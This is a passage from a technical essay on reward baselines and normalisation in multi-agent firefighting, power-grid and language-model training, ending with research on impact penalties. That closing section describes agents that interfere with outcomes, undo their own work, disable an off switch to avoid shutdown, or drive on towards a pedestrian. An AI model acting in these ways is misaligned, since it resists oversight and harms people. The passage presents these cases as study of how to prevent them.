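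In his wildfire simulator, Moghaddasi avoids the problem by restoring the random number generator and replaying only one step. In a test on 32 saved moments, under an earlier version of the simulator's rules, he found that the variance was 934 times lower with shared draws than with independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.999 between the two replays, if both vary equally. The correlation is so high because the replays last a single step and differ only in the few cells that one agent treated. Two whole fires have much longer to diverge, so sharing draws is unlikely to reduce the variance of the saving L0 − L1 as much.

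### A baseline for each member of a team

When several agents share one reward, a crew that achieved nothing gets the same reward as the crew that stopped the fire. Working out how much each agent contributed is the *credit assignment problem*. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer proposed the difference reward as a solution. They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never lived.

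Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, define it in a form equivalent to

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

G is now the team's result, z is the set of all the agents' actions, and z₋ᵢ is the same set without agent i's action. The constant cᵢ is a default action, such as doing nothing, that replaces agent i's action. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any action that raises Dᵢ also raises G. This is the same proof as for L0, with the teammates' actions treated as part of the scenario. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the teammates.

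The proof covers only one agent changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* notes that when the team has reached its best result, no agent can do better by changing alone. But a team can also reach a worse result where this is true, because improving on it would require two agents to change together.

Tumer and Agogino tested the reward in FACET, NASA's simulator of US air traffic. Each of 20 agents controlled one point on the flight routes and set the required distance between aircraft passing it. The team's score combined delays and congestion, and scores closer to zero were better. The table gives the results for 300 aircraft and two congested areas.

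| Method | Traffic simulations | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of many random plans | 2,100 | −639.0 |
| Same team reward for every agent | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Estimated difference reward (better of two versions) | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | −219.9 |

The exact difference reward needs 21 simulations for each learning step, one for the whole team and one without each agent. With 2,100 simulations, agents trained on it had only 100 learning steps, but they still did much better than agents trained on the team reward, which had 2,100. The estimated version did even better with the same amount of computation, because it replaced the extra simulations with averages of past results. The estimate assumed that each aircraft was affected mostly by a single agent, which would be less reasonable for crews working on the same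 fire.

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) replaced the extra simulations with a neural network. Its method, COMA, trains this network, called a *critic*, to predict the team's return from the situation and all the agents' actions. An agent's credit is the predicted return for the action it took, minus the average prediction for all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. This average doesn't depend on the chosen action, so subtracting it leaves the expected policy update unchanged. In battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA did better on average than the other methods of its type that the paper tested.

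COMA also avoids choosing a default action, which can be difficult. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a problem with calculating a reward by removing an agent completely. Several language models each describe one region of a medical scan, and another model combines their notes into a report. Deleting one set of notes gives the combining model an input it would never receive in normal use, so the difference in quality partly reflects how well that model handles the missing notes.

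*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that a counterfactual baseline leaves the average update unbiased if the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's action. The proof that it also reduces noise compared with a shared reward needs a further condition, so a counterfactual baseline isn't certain to reduce noise in a team.

### The FLARE wildfire experiment

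Moghaddasi built his simulator, FLARE, to compare exact credit with COMA's learned substitute. Each fire starts in a random 5 × 5 square on a 64 × 64 map and lasts up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it. At every step, each of the eight agents picks one of 20 actions, which combine a move with a type of suppression such as spraying water or digging a fireline.

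The exact credit is the one-step difference reward, which the simulator calculates by replay. Moghaddasi compared it with three other kinds of feedback. He trained eight teams with each kind, using matching random seeds, and tested them all on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, up to a cap, averaged over the map.

| Feedback to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
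| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for suppression on or next to burning cells | 24.7% |
| Replayed credit | 20.9% |
| Learned credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

Replayed credit gave the lowest burn score in all eight sets of matched runs. It beat the shared reward by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 7.7). The agents with the shared reward also had a value function that took the whole fire as input, but this wasn't enough to match replayed credit. The value function couldn't predict the fire's random spread at the next step or tell one agent's contribution from another's.

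Replayed credit also had the advantage under rules that made ground crews refill their water and let firelines start from burned ground as well as from the map's edge. The burn score was 11.3% with replayed credit, 17.5% with the local reward and 21.2% with the shared reward.

The experiment's main limit is that one-step credit gives no reward for firelines dug well ahead of the fire. The teams seem to have adapted to this. On one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, crews trained with replayed credit mostly stayed at the fire's edge and sprayed it. The fire went out after 69 steps with a burn score of 4.0%, compared with about 18% for the team with the shared reward.

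The proof for difference rewards also applies only within a step. Each replay starts from a fire that the agent's own earlier actions have shaped, so maximizing the total of one-step credits doesn't necessarily minimize the burned area. In this experiment the two goals were close enough for the credit to help a lot, but FLARE may be a favourable case. Its main scenario has flat ground, uniform fuel and wind without a direction, and ground crews have unlimited water by default. In tests under earlier rules, a simple scripted strategy did better than the agents with replayed credit when there were three ignition points or extra aircraft, although the script could see the whole fire and everyone's position. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps, which would count some of the benefit of firelines.

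### Why the learned credit failed

The critics in FLARE were trained to predict the team's return, and the four that Moghaddasi examined most closely explained 91% to 95% of its variation. To check their credit estimates, he went back to saved moments, replayed each of an agent's 20 actions to the end of the fire several times, and compared the results with the critic's predictions. The learned credit was 9 to 42 times too large.

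Both findings can be true because credit is a small difference between large numbers. For one critic, the typical error in the predicted return was 0.0117, about 80 times the typical credit measured by replay (0.00014). An error that hardly matters for predicting the return can therefore be far larger than the credit. Common random numbers solve this problem in a simulator because the same luck affects both runs and cancels out, whereas a critic's errors for two different actions need not cancel.

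The critic also learns only from the action that the agent took, so it has to estimate the value of the other 19 actions from other situations. Its rankings of the 20 actions were almost the same for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a typical correlation of 0.98 to 0.99, and they had been just as similar before training. In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases that Moghaddasi checked, depending on the critic, none of the actions changed the result in any replay, yet the critic still gave them different credit.

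The size of the error may not have harmed the agents, because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. Credit that was 20 times too large but otherwise correct would have done no damage. It matters more whether the critics ranked the actions correctly, but Moghaddasi couldn't determine this because even 256 replays per action left too much noise.

Four of the eight teams with learned credit had stopped learning after their action scores went beyond a limit in the software. Removing the limit didn't help. Teams trained without it had a burn score of 27.3% and did worse than teams with the shared reward in all eight pairs of runs. Training the critic on replayed results for some of the untaken actions lowered the burn score to 26.9%, still no better than the shared reward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) had also found that exact difference rewards do better than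 COMA, so the result probably doesn't depend on the details of FLARE. But it is evidence about COMA-style critics, not about every way of learning credit.

### When two agents do the same job

Exact difference rewards can also fail when agents duplicate each other's work. Suppose a fire would burn 1,000 cells if nobody fought it, and either of two crews could hold it to 100. If both crews fight the fire, together they save 900 cells. But removing either crew changes nothing, because the other still holds the fire to 100 cells, so each crew gets a reward of zero.

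In FLARE, an agent likewise gets no reward for treating the same cells in the same way as a teammate. This encourages agents to spread out, whereas the local reward gives both of them credit. The zero is also correct, because nothing would change if only one of the two crews stopped. If one does stop, the other's reward rises to 900, which gives it a strong reason to continue. But both crews could learn to stop at about the same time, since neither loses any reward by stopping while the other works.

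The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is a different way to divide the credit. Each agent gets the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Whichever of crews A and B joins first adds 900 and the other adds nothing, so each crew gets 450.

| Situation | Team's saving | Difference reward for each crew | Shapley value for each crew |
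|---|---|---|---|
| Either crew can stop the fire alone | 900 | 0 | 450 |
| The fire stops only if both crews fight it | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| Each crew saves 450 cells at a separate fire | 900 | 450 | 450 |

Shapley values always add up to L0 − L1, the team's total saving compared with a run in which every agent is idle. Difference rewards can add up to less than this total or, when the agents need each other, to more.

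When a task needs both crews, the difference reward also gives neither crew a reason to start first, because a crew fighting the fire alone achieves nothing and earns nothing. Moghaddasi mentions a method, D++, that deals with this by adding imaginary copies of an agent and measuring how much they would improve the team's result.

Shapley values are expensive to compute exactly. With eight agents there are 256 possible teams to simulate, while difference rewards need only nine simulations.

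Shapley values can also give an agent the wrong incentive. Suppose both crews are at the first fire, which crew B can stop alone, and crew A could leave to save 300 cells at another fire. If crew A left, the team's saving would rise from 900 to 1,200 cells. Crew A's difference reward would rise from 0 to 300, but its Shapley value would fall from 450 to 300. An agent that maximised its Shapley value would therefore stay and duplicate its teammate's work. The difference reward is a better guide to what a single agent should do next, though the Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit afterwards.

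## What does dividing by the baseline's total loss change?

Dividing by L0, unlike subtracting it, can change which policy is best. In the example with a mild and a severe fire, policy B saved more cells on average than policy A (775 against 560). But policy A saved a larger average share of the cells that would have burned without intervention. It saved 60% in the mild fire and 20% in the severe one, an average of 40%, while policy B saved 25% and 30%, an average of 27.5%. An agent should therefore learn policy B if its reward is the number of cells saved, but policy A if its reward is the share saved.

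The expected normalised saving is

E[(L0 − L1)/L0] = 1 − E[L1/L0].

The 1 is the same for every policy, so maximizing the normalised saving means minimizing the average of L1/L0. This weights each scenario's loss by 1/L0. A cell saved in the mild fire adds 1/200 to that fire's score and a cell saved in the severe fire adds 1/5,000, so the cell in the mild fire counts 25 times as much.

Dividing by L0 affects the ranking of policies in the same way as changing how often each fire occurs. The two fires in the example are equally common, but the normalised saving ranks the policies as a plain count of cells would if 25 out of every 26 fires were mild.

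### When the weights matter

The weights don't affect the best policy if the agent knows L0 and can handle each scenario separately, because L0 is constant within each scenario. An agent that could tell the two fires apart would fight the mild one as policy A does and the severe one as policy B does. It would save 810 cells and 45% on average, the best result on both measures. The SimHarness agent, which sees the final extent of the unopposed fire, is close to this case.

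The weights do matter when the agent has to act before it knows L0. Suppose wind and calm weather are equally likely, and the agent must choose between two hypothetical actions before it learns the weather.

| | Cells saved in wind (L0 = 1,000) | Cells saved in calm (L0 = 10) | Expected cells saved | Expected normalised saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Action B | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

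Action A saves 40 times as many cells as action B on average, but B has the higher normalised saving. The two measures conflict in this way not only at even odds but whenever the chance of wind is between about 2.4% and about 71%. Below that range B is higher on both measures, and above it A is. A reliable forecast would remove the conflict, because the agent could choose A in wind and B in calm.

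When scenarios share a budget, dividing each saving by its own L0 can favor the plan that saves less, even if L0 is known. Suppose ten crews are shared between a 5,000-cell fire and a 200-cell fire, and each crew can save either 100 cells of the large fire or 10 cells of the small one. Sending all ten to the large fire saves 1,000 cells, or 20% of it. Sending them to the small fire saves only 100 cells, but that is 50% of it, so the average of the two shares is higher. The designer can avoid this by dividing the total saving by the total L0. Boussioux and colleagues report percentages for their crew plans that are calculated this way, so an acre counts the same in every fire.

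The weights can also matter when one neural network has to handle every scenario, because a change that improves its play in one fire may worsen it in another. A deep Q-network learns by reducing the squared errors in its predicted returns, and if the rewards are in cells, a few huge fires can produce nearly all of the squared error. Dividing by L0 may help by putting the fires on a similar scale. But it can also overcorrect, because an error of 10 cells then produces a squared error 625 times as large in a 200-cell fire as in a 5,000-cell one.

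This matters more when it is harder for one network to do well in every scenario. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one coordinator for firefighting aircraft on two regions at once, with an input that identified the region. It did about as well in each region as a coordinator trained only there. A network that had to handle thousands of different fires might do worse on some of them than a network trained only on those.

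### Small fires and very low scores

A normalised saving can't exceed 1, but it can fall far below zero when L0 is small. Suppose a fire on the 16,384-cell SimHarness map would burn only 40 cells unopposed. If the whole map were lost, the score would be (40 − 16,384)/40, or about −409, which would cancel out more than 400 perfect episodes.

Losing the whole map is an extreme case, though an agent that could light backfires to burn off fuel ahead of the flames might cause it. A more ordinary mistake is digging 30 cells of useless fireline while the fire burns the same 40 cells it would have burned anyway. This scores −0.75, whereas the same 30 wasted cells in a 4,000-cell fire would lower the score by only 0.0075. An agent that digs at random early in training could therefore learn from a few small fires that digging is generally bad.

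The score is undefined if L0 is zero, which can happen when the fire goes out at once and the designer doesn't count the ignition cell. The table shows how some common fixes affect the score for the 40-cell fire.

| Repair | Nothing lost | Fire burns 40 cells, 30 wasted on fireline | Whole map lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −0.75 | −408.6 |
| Divide by at least 400 | 0.10 | −0.075 | −40.9 |
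| Add 400 to every L0 in the denominator | 0.09 | −0.07 | −37.1 |
| Raise any score below −1 to −1 | 1 | −0.75 | −1 |

A minimum denominator turns the score into a scaled count of cells for every fire below the minimum. It also keeps the score defined when L0 is zero, so an agent that makes a harmless fire worse still gets a penalty. But the score for these small fires is no longer a share, and a perfect result in the 40-cell fire scores only 0.10. Adding a constant to the denominator has a similar effect but also lowers the scores of larger fires, so saving all of a 4,000-cell fire would score 0.91.

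Clipping, the last repair in the table, keeps the score readable but distorts the agent's choices within a scenario. Once the agent has lost 80 cells in the 40-cell fire, it has no reason to prevent further damage. It may also gamble recklessly. An action with an even chance of saving everything or losing the whole map would score 0 on average, the same as doing nothing, although its expected loss is 8,192 cells instead of 40. With slightly better odds, it would score higher than doing nothing. If the reward comes in instalments and each is clipped separately, the sum no longer telescopes.

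The designer could also exclude small fires from training, but then the agent would never learn to leave a harmless fire alone. For a training reward, a minimum denominator seems the safest of these choices because it still multiplies every reward in a scenario by the same positive number.

### Three ways to average

Averaging the shares is one way to combine results from several fires. The table applies two others to policies A and B.

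| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the shares saved | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Total saving divided by total L0 | 21.5% | 29.8% |
| 1 minus the geometric mean of L1/L0 | 43.4% | 27.5% |

Dividing the total saving by the total L0 gives the same ranking as counting cells, because the total L0 is the same for every policy. A designer who wants the agent to save as much land as possible, with rewards of a convenient size, can divide every saving by one constant, such as the average L0 over many fires.

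The *geometric mean* of n numbers is the nth root of their product. With this mean, L0 cancels out of any comparison between policies, because the geometric mean of L1/L0 equals the geometric mean of L1 divided by the geometric mean of L0, and the geometric mean of L0 is the same for every policy. Halving the loss in a fire improves the score by the same factor whether the loss falls from 10 cells to 5 or from 1,000 to 500. To train an agent on this measure, the designer would use log L0 − log L1 as the reward, in which the log L0 term doesn't affect how policies compare.

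A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so an agent that lost nothing in one fire would get a perfect score however badly it did in the others. Counting the ignition cell as burned prevents this, but losing 1 cell instead of 2 would still count as much as losing 1,000 instead of 2,000.

ARPA-E (2020), a US government agency for energy research, used geometric means in a contest for programs that plan the operation of power grids. Each scenario's score was the market surplus, the benefit of the electricity minus its cost and any penalties. The organisers took the geometric mean over each grid's scenarios, then over the grids. A large grid therefore couldn't dominate just because more money flowed through it, and a grid with many scenarios counted no more than one with few. Programs that returned no valid plan in time got a penalty score calculated with a simple solution method.

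### Dividing by the worst possible damage

A designer can avoid small denominators by dividing by the most damage that a scenario could cause. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering*, scored simulated firefighting aircraft this way, and used the same formula in their later study of two regions:

score = 1 − ¼ (burned area/maximum + cost/maximum + emissions/maximum + casualties/maximum) − escape.

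The last term is 1 if the fire leaves the region and 0 otherwise, so the score lies between −1 and 1. The agent's reward at each step is the change in this score. No idle run is necessary, because the maximums come from the region, such as its population for casualties.

Dividing by the maximums also determines how much each kind of damage counts. Losing 1% of the population lowers the score as much as burning 1% of the maximum area. One death counts for more in a small town than in a large one, just as a cell counts for more in a small fire.

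Most fires do far less damage than the maximum, so the damage terms can be tiny. In the later study's easier region, modelled on Palisades in California, a coordinator trained there scored 0.972 on average and random tactics scored 0.860. The fire escaped in 1.9% of runs with the trained coordinator and 12.1% with random tactics. Excluding the escape penalty, average damage was about 0.9% of the maximum with the trained coordinator and 1.9% with random tactics. Training roughly halved the damage, but this accounts for only 0.01 of the difference in score, and the escape penalty accounts for the other 0.10.

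This score also doesn't correct for how severe the fire is. When Çetinkaya and colleagues made the weather in the Palisades region hotter, drier and windier, the same trained coordinator's score fell from 0.972 to 0.346. In mild weather, even random tactics scored at least 0.995. A normalised saving would probably have shown more clearly how much the aircraft contributed.

Designers can also use the best possible result as a reference, as some do when comparing a program's speed with the hardware's limit.

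### A scale with doing nothing at zero

The L2RPN contest ("Learning to Run a Power Network"), organised by the French grid operator RTE, scored agents on one scale with several reference points. The agents had to keep a simulated power grid running for a week at low cost. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 scale, on which an immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, completing the week scored 80, and completing it with operating costs another 20% lower scored 100.

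The program in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores* finds the cost for each of these points and draws straight lines between them. If an agent causes a blackout, the program adds a charge for all the electricity consumers would have used in the rest of the week. The cost for a score of 80 comes from a reference run in which overloaded lines stay connected and a simple agent only reconnects lines that have gone out of service.

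In some weeks the grid survives even if nobody intervenes. The program then removes the 80-point mark, and an agent that only matches doing nothing scores 0. In *0 Score Issue*, the contestant djmax008 (2020) asked why an agent that had completed a whole scenario without a blackout had scored "-0.0". An organiser replied that this was not a bug, because the agent had done no better than an idle one and had not reduced the operating costs.

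The table shows scores for two invented weeks. Doing nothing leads to a total loss of 500 in the hard week, because it causes a blackout, and 100 in the easy week.

| Agent's cost | Score in the hard week | Score in the easy week |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 50 |
| 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 550 | −10 | −50 |
| 1,000 | −100 | −100 |

Cutting the cost from 100 to 90 earns 10 points in the hard week but 50 in the easy one, so the scale rewards small savings heavily in weeks when the grid is safe anyway. This could encourage an agent to take risks. In the easy week, a gamble with equal chances of costing 90 or 550 would score 0 on average, the same as safely doing nothing, although it would raise the expected cost from 100 to 320. In the hard week, the same gamble would average 40 points, compared with 80 for finishing safely at a cost of 100.

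The scale prevents the extreme scores that small denominators can cause, because every score must fall between −100 and 100. But the final ranking used a plain average over 24 weeks, which doesn't show how often an agent kept the grid running. The winners of the contest's two tracks averaged 59.26 and 51.06. Marot and colleagues report that their own rule-based system scored about 25, which they considered very decent.

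### Dividing by the spread of rewards

A similar problem has come up in training language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), in which a model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which serves as a baseline, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division gives each question its own weight, as dividing by L0 does for each fire.

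Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called the result a "question-level difficulty bias". If a model gets four out of eight answers right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and each right answer gets a score of 1. If it gets only one right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and that answer gets a score of 2.65. Very easy and very hard questions have small standard deviations, so dividing by them gives those questions more weight.

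Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact weight for large groups. If p is the chance of a right answer, an improvement in p counts in proportion to

1/√(p(1 − p)).

This factor is 2 for a question that the model gets right half the time and about 4.6 for one that it gets right 5% or 95% of the time. In a calculation applying the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for a small language model, dividing raised the share of the training signal that came from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight answers, the share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

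Unlike L0, which is fixed for each fire, the standard deviation depends on how well the model currently does, so a question's weight changes during training. GRPO also has its own version of the zero baseline. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen for 44% of the problems with groups of eight. Some training methods discard these groups and sample others. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that discarding them biases the estimated value of an answer, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

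Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. In their experiment, it kept the model's reasoning performance while making its wrong answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also omits a division by the length of the answer, which affects length directly, so the experiment doesn't show what removing the standard deviation contributed.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, arguing that it works as an adaptive step size. When a model gets nearly all or nearly none of its answers right, its success rate responds more smoothly to changes in its parameters, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing raised accuracy after 300 training steps by about 3 percentage points on easier questions and 7 on harder ones, though the gap later narrowed.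 Dividing made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model on a training set it could already mostly solve.

These gains are compatible with a difficulty bias. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the chance of a right answer, so the best policy for any single question is the same with or without the division. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, each question had its own parameter, so improving on one never hurt another. Dividing still raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions to 99% after 150 steps, compared with 88% without it, because the model learned them faster.

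Larger training projects have found that whether and how to divide makes little difference when answers are simply right or wrong. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found similar performance from dividing by each question's standard deviation, dividing by that of a whole batch of answers, and not dividing at all. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference either. Both projects chose to divide by a single figure for many questions, which gives every question in the batch the same weight. Even this can cause trouble late in training, when most remaining differences are small. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) found that removing a batch-wide division improved results on validation problems.

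Dividing by each question's standard deviation is harder to justify when rewards are graded, as they are in firefighting. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 become the same as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 after the division, although the first three answers differ far more in quality. Its test model improved faster without the division. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that an answer scoring slightly higher than an otherwise equal group gets as strong an update as a single right answer among wrong ones, even if the difference is noise.

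The division can also cancel the weight a designer chose for part of a reward. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes a reward with a small penalty for long answers. When all the answers to a question were right, their rewards differed only because of length, so dividing by the standard deviation made the penalty equally strong whatever size the researchers had chosen. The model's answers quickly became shorter, and its accuracy fell sharply.

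## What counts as doing nothing?

A designer who compares the results of an agent's actions with the results of doing nothing has to decide what "nothing" means. A firefighting robot could stand still from the start, stop halfway through its work or never arrive, and the fire could spread differently in each case. The table lists the main definitions of doing nothing. A *null action*, or no-op, represents doing nothing for one step.

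| Baseline | What the designer compares the agent's result with |
|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was when the agent started |
| Never deployed | the world if nobody had switched the agent on |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had taken null actions since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had taken a null action at the latest step only |
| Future inaction | the world if the agent takes null actions from now on |
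| Known safe policy | the world if the agent follows a simple policy that experts trust |

The first three are fixed baselines. Stepwise and future inaction are influenced baselines, because they start from the situation the agent has already created. A safe-policy baseline can be either fixed or influenced, depending on where its run starts.

The second and third candidates can differ a lot, even though they look alike. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. A robot that stands still may block a road, or its presence may lead the fire service to keep a human crew at home.

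Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the never-deployed baseline for hypothetical, very powerful AI systems. The signal that switches the AI on would pass through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, and would have a tiny chance of failing. The baseline is the world the AI would expect if the signal had failed. They concede that people would probably try again, so the comparison must exclude those later attempts. The same problem arises with a wildfire, because if the robot failed to start, the fire service would send somebody else.

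### Penalties for changing the world

Researchers have studied the choice most closely for impact penalties. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the agent's action and s′ is the baseline state. The *deviation* d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* illustrates the trade-off between reward and penalty with a vase and an omelette. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room will walk around a vase, because the penalty for knocking it over is larger than the reward for saving time. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking them.

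The deviation also needs a definition. A simple one is how hard it would be to get from the current state to the baseline state. The *reachability* of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps that the best route takes. It is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. The *unreachability* penalty is 1 − R(s; s′). Its weakness is that any irreversible change incurs the full penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free.

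*Relative reachability* fixes this by considering every state that the agent might want to reach:

d = the average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Suppose a small world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline state. If the agent pushes a crate into a corner and can then reach only four, the penalty is 0.6 (ignoring how many steps it takes to reach each state). If it moves the crate aside and can still reach nine, the penalty is 0.1.

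*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of other goals. For each goal, the designer compares the best return the agent could get from s with the best it could get from s′, and averages the absolute differences. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, chose the other goals at random and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent side effects. They penalized increases in ability as well as decreases, because an agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one that lets people turn it off. A penalty for lost ability alone would not cover this case.

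Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by everything the agent could attain after a null action, so it becomes a share of that total, much like the normalised saving. This makes the weight easy to interpret when the agent reaches the goal. Reaching it ends the episode and leaves nothing else to attain, so the penalty before weighting is 1. If the goal is worth 1 and the weight is above 1, the penalty exceeds the reward and the agent never finishes the task.

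### The sushi and the vase

Two small simulated worlds show how the more obvious baselines fail. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* places an agent on a grid with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each action.

In the first world, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner at the end, who eats it. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. It should leave the sushi on the belt. In the second world, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and it should then leave the vase where it is until the episode ends after 20 steps.

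The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, with 20 repetitions of each setting. The researchers scored them with a hidden measure, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired one. For every penalty, they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a poor choice among these values doesn't explain the failures. The table shows the results for relative reachability with discounting.

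| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the sushi off the belt | rescues the vase |
| Inaction | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi alone | rescues the vase |

In the sushi world, the agent scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and 0.8 with no penalty, so the penalty made its behaviour worse. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can never reach a state that contains it, and the penalty counts this as damage. The agent avoids the penalty by taking the sushi away. This is called *interference* because the agent stops a change that would have happened without it, for no purpose connected with its task.

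The inaction baseline solves this because the diner eats the sushi in the idle run too. But in the vase world it leads to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work after collecting the reward. The vase breaks in the idle run, so an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent loses reward at every step until the vase breaks.

Suppose the unattended vase would break at step 5, and from then on the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 for each step the vase is intact. Keeping the vase safe until step 20 brings a total penalty of 8, while putting it back on the belt, so that it breaks at step 8, brings only 1.5. The agent has already collected its reward of 50 and gets nothing more for an intact vase, so a smaller β doesn't remove the incentive to put it back.

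The result depends partly on the deviation measure. Under discounted relative reachability, an agent with an intact vase is a few steps further from every state with a broken one, and this counts as lost reachability. Without discounting, only irreversible losses count. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset and didn't put the vase back.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with attainable utility in five small worlds, one of which used the conveyor belt and vase. The version with an inaction baseline put the vase back. The version with a starting-state baseline stopped a moving pallet from reaching a person, a second case of interference. The only version to pass all five tests combined a stepwise baseline, a forecast of later effects and a penalty for both increases and decreases. These worlds are too small to show how often the failures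 would occur elsewhere, but they show that the incentives exist and that the choice of baseline causes them.

### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it penalizes each change only once, at the step when the agent makes it. But comparing states right after the action misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it falls, a null action would not save it, so the vase also breaks in the baseline.

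The usual way to penalize an action for its delayed effects is an *inaction rollout*. The designer simulates two futures, one from the state after the agent's action and one from the state after a null action, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the reward penalizes the agent as soon as it puts the vase there. Stepwise inaction with rollouts therefore treats "doing nothing" as taking no action from the current step onward.

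In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch in one of its first two steps. Its only other goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 per step. At their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. After one null action, the agent could still disable it at the next step, which is worth 249, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. A rollout captures the much larger loss from continuing to do nothing, since the agent would be shut down and lose nearly all of the 250. Their agent without rollouts disabled the switch at ordinary penalty weights, while the version with rollouts did not.

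A rollout also has to be long enough to include delayed effects. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, so they would miss a vase that broke after that step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares them at every later step, with declining weights.

### Closing the door again

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no incentive to prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a null action also leads to the broken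 vase, so leaving it open adds no further penalty.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car will then hold its speed unless the agent acts. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, but the collision then becomes the default outcome, so the agent gets no further penalty for driving on and would probably get one for stopping.

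Some offsetting is therefore good, such as closing the door, which undoes a change that was only a means to the task. Putting the vase back on the belt is bad because it undoes the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a run that is idle from the start and using the task reward to preserve what the task is meant to achieve. The agent would earn a reward at every step while the vase is intact, not just once for rescuing it. In the invented example, a reward of 1 per step would outweigh the penalty of 0.5, so the agent would keep the vase safe.

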